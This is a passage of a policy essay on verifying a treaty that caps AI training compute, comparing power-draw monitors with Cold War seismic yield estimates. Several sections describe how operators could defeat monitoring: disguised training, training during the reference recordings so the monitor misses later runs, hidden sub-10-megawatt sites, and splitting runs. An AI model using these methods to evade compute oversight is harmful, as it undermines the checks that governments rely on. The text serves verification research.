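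An operator can also spread the training over a longer period. Using 1 percent of the capacity of 10,000 chips for about 116 days provides as much computation as using all of it for 28 hours. The slower run leaves plenty of time for an investigation but produces a much weaker signal, so the monitoring body would have to keep cumulative totals, as nuclear inspectors do.

### What moves the figure

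The time needed to cross a legal limit depends on the hardware, but the time needed to reach a dangerous capability also depends on the training method, and methods are improving quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 H100s two years to reach now could take them four months next year and about three weeks the year after. Skill also reduces the material needed for a nuclear bomb, though less dramatically. By Cochran's figures, a 20-kiloton weapon requires 6 kilograms of plutonium for a state with low technical capability and 3 for one with high capability.

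Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One reply pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, since the claim was only about "most" of them. At 10²⁶ FLOP, matching those models would still take a state a hundred times the draft's limit, or almost four months on 10,000 H100s. If training became six times more efficient each year, the computation needed would fall to the draft's limit in about two and a half years.

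That projection may be too fast for small clusters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. His invented example is a technique that improves efficiency fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 10% at 10²⁰. A rate measured on the largest models might therefore overstate what someone could do with 16 chips. The draft treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, which could slow the gains if states could enforce it.

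A violator can save more time by starting from an existing model. After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers improve a model through further training such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers turned to this later training at roughly the same time as the speedup. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, a measure some developers have proposed for pacing AI, does not capture this later training at all.

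Under a FLOP limit, the time a state saves by starting from an existing model depends on how training is counted. If the total includes earlier training, a state with a permitted model of 9 × 10²³ FLOP is only 10²³ FLOP short of the limit, and 10,000 H100s could cover that in under three hours. If each run counts separately, the state could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP to a far larger model without breaking the rule. The nuclear table addresses the same problem with shorter conversion times for material closer to weapon form. A training treaty could likewise base its inspection schedule on the most capable model a state already has. That schedule would still miss gains that need no training. For example, Daley notes that letting a finished model reason for longer can give it new abilities.

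Preparation adds to the time a violation takes. Someone has to assemble the chips, collect data and test the code on smaller runs, which can take far longer than the final run and gives the monitoring body more to find. Relying on that extra time would be risky, because a state could do much of the preparation under cover of permitted research. The IAEA assumes that everything is ready before the diversion starts, and the same assumption would be a sensible default here.

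Moving the trained model to another site adds little delay. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each is a terabyte of data, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. Using the model on a large scale takes longer and requires chips. If the treaty also covers most of the world's large clusters, inspectors might still be able to deny the violator much of the benefit after training has ended.

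### Whether a short breakout time justifies weaker proof

A short breakout time makes waiting more harmful, because there may be nothing left to prevent tomorrow, so the body should intervene at a lower probability of violation. Suppose the body orders a five-day pause of a suspicious job. Operators routinely save their progress, so a wrongly paused simulation loses time but little work. If failing to pause a forbidden run is 19 times as harmful as pausing a permitted job, the cost formula gives a threshold of 5 percent. An alarm that raises the probability of a violation from 0.1 percent to 9 percent is then enough to justify a pause, though far too little for a finding of guilt.

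Fast systems check often, and each check can produce a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per check, monthly checks would cause about one false alarm per site every eight years. Hourly checks would cause about 88 a year, and if each led to a five-day pause, the site would hardly ever run. To keep false alarms as rare as under monthly checks, the hourly test would need a false alarm rate about 730 times lower. In practice, one unusual job would set off many alarms in a row, and a single explanation could clear them all, so the real burden would be smaller. But an hour of power readings contains less information than a month of them, which makes that lower rate harder to achieve.

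Nuclear planners faced a more dangerous version of this problem. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, the strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that a missile force able to react within fifteen minutes poses "an awful choice" when a warning is uncertain. As an alternative to better warning, he proposed a force that could survive an attack, such as missiles in submarines or hardened silos, so that nobody had to launch on an ambiguous signal. Governments could therefore make up for some weakness in either warning or survivability by spending on the other.

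### Buying time for better evidence

Limits on hardware could lengthen the breakout time under a training treaty. With a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, a breakout time of at least 30 days requires that no more than about 390 H100s be able to train together. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists restrictions on bandwidth and processing speed among the controls in treaty proposals. Slow connections between small groups of chips could hold back training more than inference, because large training runs need chips to exchange results constantly, while many inference jobs can run within one group. If slow connections cut a 10,000-chip cluster's training efficiency from 50 to 5 percent, its breakout time would rise from 28 hours to 11.6 days.

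Suppose examining the code and logs takes a week and the result, like the alarm, is 99 times as likely if there was a violation. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability of a violation from 1 in 1,000 to about 91 percent. An unrestricted cluster of 10,000 chips could complete six forbidden runs before the examination ended. The restricted cluster would still need more than four more days to finish its first run, so the treaty could require the stronger evidence and still prevent the violation.

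The restrictions would burden permitted training and any simulation that needs fast connections. Developers are working on training methods that need less communication, which would shorten the breakout time again. The restrictions also wouldn't affect chips that the monitoring body doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just below that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. They also cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

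Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become too hard to find as violations require less computation, but inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed when the treaty began. The treaty's drafters could also make an undeclared cluster a breach in itself. Inspectors who found one could then shut it down by proving that the chips were there, without having to show within a day what they were computing.

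## Physical measurements of chips: what an alarm proves

Large clusters need continuous monitoring, but the operator controls the chips and could falsify their activity records. Chips cannot run without drawing power, giving off heat and moving data, so inspectors could instead measure these with their own instruments outside the chips. Researchers have recently detected training this way with high reliability, at least on single chips and in simulations. However, an alarm from these instruments can have causes other than forbidden training, and on a large cluster even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms.

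### Why training looks different from outside

In training, a chip runs data forward through the model and then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change (the gradients). Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But a power meter does not show how much text the chips processed, so inspectors have to look at how the power changes over time.

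In a large training run, thousands of chips compute in parallel, pause to exchange their gradients, and start again, often about once a second. Their power draw drops during each exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a published model in which power draw drops by about 30 percent, while *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in fractions of a second. Either drop would make the site's power draw rise and fall at regular intervals. If a job runs on several campuses at once, power draw at every campus follows the same pattern, and *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how this pattern can appear in measurements grid operators already collect.

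Power draw is less regular during inference. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), chips shift rapidly between reading prompts, which takes heavy computation; generating replies, which draws less power; and idling. Servers also add and drop users' requests at every step, so the power fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

Network traffic should also differ between training and inference, because large training runs exchange far more data between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart add that inference can work with data flowing through the chips in only one direction, whereas training sends gradients back. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could tap the links between servers, but tapping an individual chip's connections would be very difficult. Encryption could hide the contents of the traffic but not its volume.

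Heat measurements are less informative. Infrared satellite images may show that a data center is in constant use, but a building warms and cools too slowly to reveal a one-second rhythm.

Scher and Thiergart call these differences between training and inference speculative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could become harder to tell apart as they converge.

### Recognizing violations or recognizing permitted work

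Researchers can use such measurements to build a classifier. They record labeled examples of training, inference and other work, then fit a program that sorts new recordings into those categories. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate, even for models that were not among its examples. The parameter update was the most recognizable part of training, probably because the chip then spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, which draws less power.

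Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and data traffic once a second. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the recordings that contained no training. The operator controls the hardware and software that these readings pass through, so the result holds only if the chips are protected against false readings.

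Both teams also tried to disguise training. Their classifiers caught most attempts, but on the hardest unfamiliar disguises, detection fell to 43 percent for Rahman and Tajdari and 48 percent for Gargiulo and Kulp. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate to at least 98 percent by adding another test. A state would have more time and money to look for weaknesses than either team had.

With a one-class model, inspectors record only the work that the operator has declared, and the model flags anything that departs from that record. They don't need examples of forbidden training or of every possible disguise. Training is also harder to disguise, because it has to resemble the declared work, while a classifier may accept anything that doesn't look like training. The drawback is that the model flags all unfamiliar work, even if it is permitted.

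### An experiment on one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a one-class model on 23.4 hours of supply current recordings from one H200 chip. All the AI work used one model architecture with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of its current pattern. An algorithm fitted to the declared work then scored how unusual each new window was. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. For continuous monitoring, a new window started every second, and an alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

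The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding episodes that began while an alarm was already on. None of the disguises adapted to the monitor, although a determined state's would.

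The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test day included less than half an hour of text generation, which set off no alarms, and no prompt reading. The low alarm rate is therefore mainly evidence about how the monitor performs on an idle chip.

All these results depend on the reference. When Kimpson left idling and prompt reading out of it, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Inspectors could make the same mistake by failing to record part of the declared work, which would set off alarms even if no one had cheated. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the constant alarms show that something is wrong.

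Failures that raise no alarm are more dangerous. In another test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to fit the model but included it in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on text generation or idling. An operator could deliberately cause the same kind of failure by running training while inspectors made the reference recordings. In some of Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in those recordings was enough to hide later training.

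The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors can show that the monitor works. Kimpson recommends that inspectors make the reference recording over several sessions and ensure that no training takes place during it. A monitor using a reference from about four minutes of one session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also run known training periodically to check that the monitor flags it. This check would have exposed the monitor with the misplaced threshold, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. The check also needs to include training that closely resembles the declared work, because some monitors missed such training even though they still recognized ordinary training.

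### From one chip to ten thousand

If 10,000 chips each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the monitors would together raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. If alarms occur at random and independently, a standard 95 percent interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 events. Dividing these limits by the hours of recording gives the rates below.

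| Basis for the estimate | False alarms per chip per hour | False alarms per hour on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | 1,100 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.003 | 29 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.63 | 6,300 |
| Upper bound for text generation only, no alarms in 0.475 hours | 6.3 | 63,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to a busy data center, and it shows that half an hour without an alarm establishes little. To be 95 percent confident that 10,000 chips would produce less than one false alarm a day, inspectors would need about 720,000 chip-hours without a false alarm. The 10,000 chips could run for that many chip-hours in three days, but the test would work only if their alarms were independent and the inspectors were sure that nobody was training.

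Inspectors could reduce the number of alarms by ignoring brief ones. The one false alarm lasted no more than about 15 seconds, so a one-minute minimum would have removed it. But even zero false alarms in 8.8 hours would be consistent with up to 3,400 an hour on 10,000 chips. Inspectors could also require repeated alarms. At the observed rate, and if alarms are independent, only about two of the 10,000 chips would raise three or more false alarms in a given hour. Waiting for repeated alarms would matter little when a forbidden run takes a day.

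Large training runs also need many chips at once, so inspectors could respond only when at least 100 chips raise an alarm in the same minute. At the observed rate, about 19 of the 10,000 chips would raise a false alarm in a typical minute. If false alarms were independent, they would practically never reach 100 in the same minute, whereas a forbidden run on 1,000 chips should trigger alarms on nearly all of them. A run on fewer than 100 chips could escape this rule, but it would need about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves time to find it with a slower check for chips that stay in alarm.

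Agreement among chips helps much less if their false alarms have a common cause. A software update or a new version of the declared model could change the power pattern of all 10,000 chips at once. If that happened once a month, the site would have a false alarm once a month whether the rule required 100 chips or 5,000. The day-to-day changes Kimpson observed are a reason to take this seriously, although an experiment on one chip can't show whether many chips would change together.

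A single meter on the site's power supply removes the need to combine thousands of separate alarms. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and used a method that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute windows, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. With 288 windows a day, that rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every site.

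They therefore accumulated evidence over many windows. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of permitted windows that look at least as much like training. They then multiplied a running total, which starts at 1, by

1 / (2√p).

A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Five consecutive windows with p = 0.01 would be enough. The multiplier averages 1 or less for permitted work, so if the windows are independent, permitted work has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the alarm, however long the inspectors watch.

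In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms. It detected 87 percent of training runs within a day even under the most effective disguise the researchers tried, which nearly doubled the computation needed. Inspectors would have a far more manageable workload. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and restarting the test daily at each one would produce a false alarm about every two days.

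These figures come entirely from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements to check their model of inference against. They also warn that false alarms at a real site could be correlated, for example if a background job runs for weeks. In that case, many suspicious windows would add much less evidence than the multiplication implies.

### What an alarm is evidence of

If the monitor from the single-chip experiment had been running at the data center where the physics group borrowed the chips, the group's simulation would almost certainly have set it off. Kimpson found that the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. Hidden training, openly run training and non-AI work all received similar scores, so a higher score would not have been stronger evidence of training.

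An alarm's strength as evidence depends on which explanations the body is comparing. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows and 0.6 percent of windows with declared text generation, so an alarm favors training over declared text generation by a likelihood ratio of roughly 170. The ratio between training and an undeclared simulation is about one, so an alarm does little to distinguish them. If undeclared simulations are ten times as common as forbidden training, then even if the monitor never flags declared work, only about one alarm in eleven will come from training and the rest will come from simulations.

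A classifier could help separate these explanations. Kimpson's classifier raised no alarms during almost an hour of non-AI work, so the absence of an alarm would support the physics group's account. But classifiers can misclassify other permitted work as training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on simulated power data from five activities that do not train a model, including a non-AI calculation that cycles as training does and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. All three labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings of each activity as training.

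Making a classifier harder to fool can also make it raise more false alarms. Kimpson refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The version that included disguised examples caught hidden training that the other missed, but it also labeled every window of declared prompt reading as training. The other version mislabeled 2.4 percent of those windows. A treaty body that chose the first version would miss fewer violations but would also accuse operators who were only serving users.

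Even correctly detecting training computations does not prove that anyone produced a trained model. Kimpson's monitor also flagged every window of a run that calculated updates and then discarded them. An alarm also does not show whether a run exceeded the legal limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone only weakly constrain the amount of hidden computation, though rerunning the declared work can help.

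Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate and may have a legitimate explanation. An alarm shows that the chip's activity departed from the reference, but inspectors need other evidence to establish whether forbidden training was the cause. A treaty could make the departure more significant by requiring operators to declare every job. Failing to declare the physics group's simulation would then be a reporting breach, and a reliable monitor could provide strong evidence of that breach without proving the accusation of training.

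## Measuring against a legal limit: Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton ceiling

Once inspectors have shown that a cluster trained a model, they may still have to prove that the run was larger than the treaty allowed. The United States had a similar problem with Soviet nuclear tests. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1974 and observed from 1976, no underground weapon test could exceed 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could easily detect and identify explosions of that size, but there was dispute over exactly how large they were.

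The limit came from US officials, not from seismology. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state then raised the figure to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted on it.

### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends P waves, a kind of pressure wave, through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure the size of these waves at many stations, correct for distance and average the results. This gives a magnitude, m_b, on a logarithmic scale. They relate it to the yield Y in kilotons with a formula of the form

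m_b = A + B log₁₀ Y + bias correction.

The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for differences between test sites. The US government classified its constants, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a version for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25 m_b − 4.95.

With this formula, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

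The explosions of known yield were mainly American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains why they were a poor guide to the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan is cold and transmits them well. The same explosion therefore looks much larger in Kazakhstan. The United States had already seen this effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

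The largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan had magnitudes of about 6.2. A Nevada test of that magnitude would have a yield of about 630 kilotons. Subtracting a bias correction of 0.2 from the magnitude lowers the estimate to 355 kilotons, a correction of 0.35 lowers it to 230, and a correction of 0.45 lowers it to 173. The size of the correction therefore mostly determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating on a large scale.

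Seismologists could estimate the correction without Soviet help. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock, so they provide a second yield estimate that depends much less on the site. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that comparing the two kinds of wave suggested a bias of 0.3 to 0.4. Evernden and Marsh favored 0.45 for Kazakhstan and got the same figure from a separate method based on P-wave travel times. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* also found a large bias in tests from 1976 to 1982.

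In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring center agreed that a correction was necessary, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This raised the chance of mistaking lawful tests for violations. Preferring false alarms to missed violations can be reasonable, but the panel had already built that preference into the measurement, so an official who then demanded less proof because a missed violation would be harmful was counting the same concern twice.

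### "Likely" violations and the dissent

In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. He acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous and that the government had reached no definitive conclusion (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration reaffirmed the finding in a February 1985 report (Reagan Library, 1985) and again that December, in a report quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

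A month later, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) adopted a new method that lowered its yield estimates by about 20 percent. Outside panels commissioned by the Air Force and a Pentagon research agency had recommended changing the procedures, according to *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (Gordon, 1986). Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, objected that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. Some tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but seismologists generally thought that measurement error could explain them. The administration nevertheless repeated its finding in March 1987.

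The head of the US arms control agency defended the finding in 1988. He testified that the United States called violations likely because it could not yet meet its goal of verifying Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. His argument treated a failure to prove compliance as evidence of cheating, so it would have justified the same accusation even if every Soviet test had been lawful.

The administration's supporters were more convincing when they argued that the monitoring was weak. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* pointed out that any finding depended on interpreting signals received thousands of miles away, and that the Soviets were refusing to negotiate improvements. These problems were a reason to seek better measurements, but they did not show that any test had exceeded 150 kilotons.

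Some critics also claimed more than they could prove. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says the accusations were known to be false when first made. But even with the large correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five of the largest tests. They thought the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, or the correction or another part of the conversion might be slightly wrong.

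The strongest evidence against the accusation came from applying the same methods to American tests. Depending on the correction used, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that about as many US tests did too. If the American tests were lawful, a compliant state was about as likely as a violator to produce such readings, so they gave little support to the charge. The office concluded that the Soviet tests followed a pattern consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

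### One reading and a series of readings

In the 1980s US officials usually described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two at 95 percent confidence. For a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 percent of readings would then fall between 75 and 300. The errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.35. The chance that a test of true yield Y reads above the limit is therefore the share of a standard bell curve above

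ln(150 / Y) / 0.35.

For a 100-kiloton test, this value is about 1.15, and 13 percent of the curve lies above it. The table compares a factor of two with a factor of 1.3, the accuracy that US officials claimed for a newer method. The last column shows the results if every reading is also 50 percent too high, which is roughly the error from using a bias correction of 0.2 when the right one is 0.35.

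| True yield | Reads above 150 kt, factor of 2 | Reads above 150 kt, factor of 1.3 | Factor of 2, all readings 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kt | 13% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 125 kt | 30% | 9% | 74% |
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% | 87% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| 300 kt | 98% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Instruments will measure a lawful test of exactly 150 kilotons as above the limit half the time, however precise they are. When yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a reading above the limit is only 1.6 times as likely from a 200-kiloton test as from a 150-kiloton one. Such readings are therefore weak evidence of a violation, and a state that tests near the limit will produce many of them.

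Suppose the monitoring state makes an accusation only when a reading exceeds 300 kilotons, so that a test at the 150-kiloton limit has a 2.5 percent chance of causing a false accusation. It would then catch only 13 percent of 200-kiloton tests. If it instead averaged the readings from 20 tests on the logarithmic scale, the random errors would mostly cancel. It could then make an accusation whenever the average exceeded about 175 kilotons, with the same 2.5 percent risk, and would catch 95 percent of programs in which every test was 200 kilotons. The average could prove that the testing state broke the limit without proving that any particular test did, so the treaty would have to allow findings about a series of tests.

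Cheating also becomes riskier when it is repeated. Defense officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less. The chance that three such tests in a row would all be measured that low is about 1 in 64,000.

That multiplication works only if the errors are independent. A wrong bias correction shifts every reading in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it. In the last column's example, 20 lawful tests at 150 kilotons would produce an average of about 225, with a 95 percent range of 193 to 263. More tests would narrow the range around the wrong answer. Even a small bias can matter. Evernden and Marsh analyzed five large tests that averaged 175 kilotons, and an error of about 0.05 in the bias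 correction would explain the whole excess over the limit. The average seems clearly above the limit only because the standard deviation they gave for it, 5 to 10 kilotons, leaves out such an error. The five were also among the highest readings, and choosing tests for their high readings tends to select those with upward random errors.

A pattern can also have several explanations. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty took effect, which some took as a sign that the Soviets had begun to exceed the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Soviets may have moved large tests there from an Arctic site. *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban* (Anderson, 1982) reported another theory, that the United States had secretly changed its calibration in 1978, in effect doubling the size of explosion it would accept, and that intelligence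 experts suspected someone had told Moscow. Even if that was true, it would not prove cheating, because as long as the American correction was too small, a Soviet test designed to measure 150 kilotons by American estimates would actually have been smaller.

Combining estimates from different kinds of waves can reduce random error. If three methods are each accurate to a factor of two and their errors are independent, their combined estimate is accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. To remove the bias, both sides must be able to establish the yield of an explosion at the site in some other way.

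### Calibrating the sites together

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion at their own test site with scientists from the other country present. The American on-site method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten meters from the device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed indicated the yield. For explosions near the 150-kiloton limit, misjudging the distance between cable and device by one meter could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

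*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988* estimated the Soviet explosion's yield at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site measurements. The combined seismic estimate was accurate to within a factor of 1.62 at 95 percent confidence. The close agreement with the on-site measurements was good evidence that the larger bias corrections had been about right, though it came from one explosion.

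At the American explosion, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine cite a Soviet news report that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140. The State Department declared the test within the limit. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 160 is consistent with anything from 123 to 208 kilotons, so the on-site reading did not prove a violation. By the same reasoning, slightly high readings of Soviet tests would not have proved violations either.

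Any error in the measured yield of a calibration explosion biases later estimates. If the on-site figure is 15 percent too high, every yield calculated from it will also be 15 percent too high. Using more calibration explosions reduces this risk, and the treaty's original protocol called for data on two in each geologically distinct testing area. The protocol did not provide for independent checks of the yields, which on-site measurement could supply.

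Calibration requires intrusive but temporary access. Some US officials feared that on-site equipment would reveal secrets about American weapons. An official quoted in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* (Gordon, 1986) replied that the equipment would improve seismic estimates enough to make the more extensive measures the CIA wanted unnecessary. Calibration also improves estimates of past tests, because it can be applied to existing recordings. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore saw the Soviet offer to allow calibration as a sign of innocence, since a state that had cheated would risk exposing itself.

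In 1990 the US government softened its charge, reporting only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The evidence fits a Soviet program that tested up to the limit without exceeding it, although it cannot rule out an occasional test slightly above 150 kilotons.

### Allowing for slight breaches

Weapons designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though they did not define "slight". Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations, according to the text of the understanding that FAS reproduces.

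This tolerance covered only errors in designing the explosion, so measurement error requires a separate margin. The Office of Technology Assessment compares it to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, a test would have to measure about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. This rule works better when measurements are accurate. If the measurement uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, about 4 percent of tests at the limit would measure above 190 kilotons, but if it is a factor of two, about a quarter would.

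A margin for measurement error also lets some real breaches pass, so the legal limit should be below the level that the parties actually fear. Let F be the factor of uncertainty and L the legal limit. To keep false accusations at the limit to 2.5 percent, the body should accuse only when a reading exceeds F × L. To catch 97.5 percent of violations at a dangerous level D, that trigger can be no higher than D / F. Both conditions hold only if

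L ≤ D / F².

With a factor of two, the limit has to be a quarter of the dangerous level, while with a factor of 1.3 it can be 59 percent. Better calibration therefore leaves more room for permitted activity.

### A training run near the limit

Inspectors' estimates of the size of a training run could have a bias similar to the one between Nevada and Kazakhstan, because they depend on utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that the operator achieves. If inspectors assume 50 percent utilization and the operator achieves 35 percent, a run of 7 × 10²³ FLOP will appear to reach a limit of 10²⁴. Measuring the running time more precisely would not remove this bias, and neither would averaging 20 runs that rely on the same assumption.

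In a joint calibration, the operator would train a model whose operations both sides could count, while inspectors recorded the power draw and running time. They would need to repeat this for each type of chip and cooling system, and after major software changes, just as seismologists needed calibration explosions for each kind of geology. The operator could cheat by making the calibration run inefficient. If the cluster achieved 25 percent utilization during calibration and 50 percent later, a training run that appeared to be at the limit would be twice the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to check the code or measure for themselves how fast the cluster could run.

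The case for tolerating slight breaches is weaker for AI training because an operator can set a training run to stop before it reaches the limit, while nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons. A treaty could reasonably excuse a counting mistake that the operator reports promptly, but it would still need a separate margin for the inspectors' measurement error.

Evidence from a series of training runs would also be less useful than evidence from a series of nuclear tests. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected to detect sustained cheating and thought that a single test slightly above the limit would bring little military advantage. A state that wants a prohibited model may need only one run, and it keeps the model afterward.

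It can also divide that run. Two training runs below the limit can produce a model above it if the second continues from the first, whereas two 150-kiloton explosions are not a test of a 300-kiloton weapon. A companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions dealt with a related problem by limiting individual explosions to 150 kilotons and groups of explosions to a total of 1,500. Under a similar cumulative limit on training, inspectors would have to prove that both runs had trained the same model.

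Even a perfect count of operations depends on what the parties agree to include. Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this problem. Both countries defined a kiloton as 10¹² calories, but the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted rule for how quickly energy had to be released to count toward the yield. In AI training, some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which can add about a third to the computation without training the model any further. A run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP without the repeated work comes to about 1.07 × 10²⁴ with it, just above a limit of 10²⁴. Unless the treaty specified which operations count, inspectors and the operator could agree on every operation the chips performed and still disagree about whether the run was legal.

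## Hardware attestation, cryptographic records and rerun workloads

A complete log of the code, data and results on a cluster would let inspectors count a training run's operations instead of estimating them from outside. However, the accused state owns the chips, writes the log and considers most of it secret. Researchers have therefore designed ways to commit the state to a record before anyone knows which part inspectors will check, and to check that part without revealing the rest.

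A treaty body has to determine separately whether such a record is authentic (meaning that it came from the chips it describes), whether it is accurate about what those chips computed, whether it is complete, and whether it shows something that the rule forbids. Failing any one of these four tests can make the record useless.

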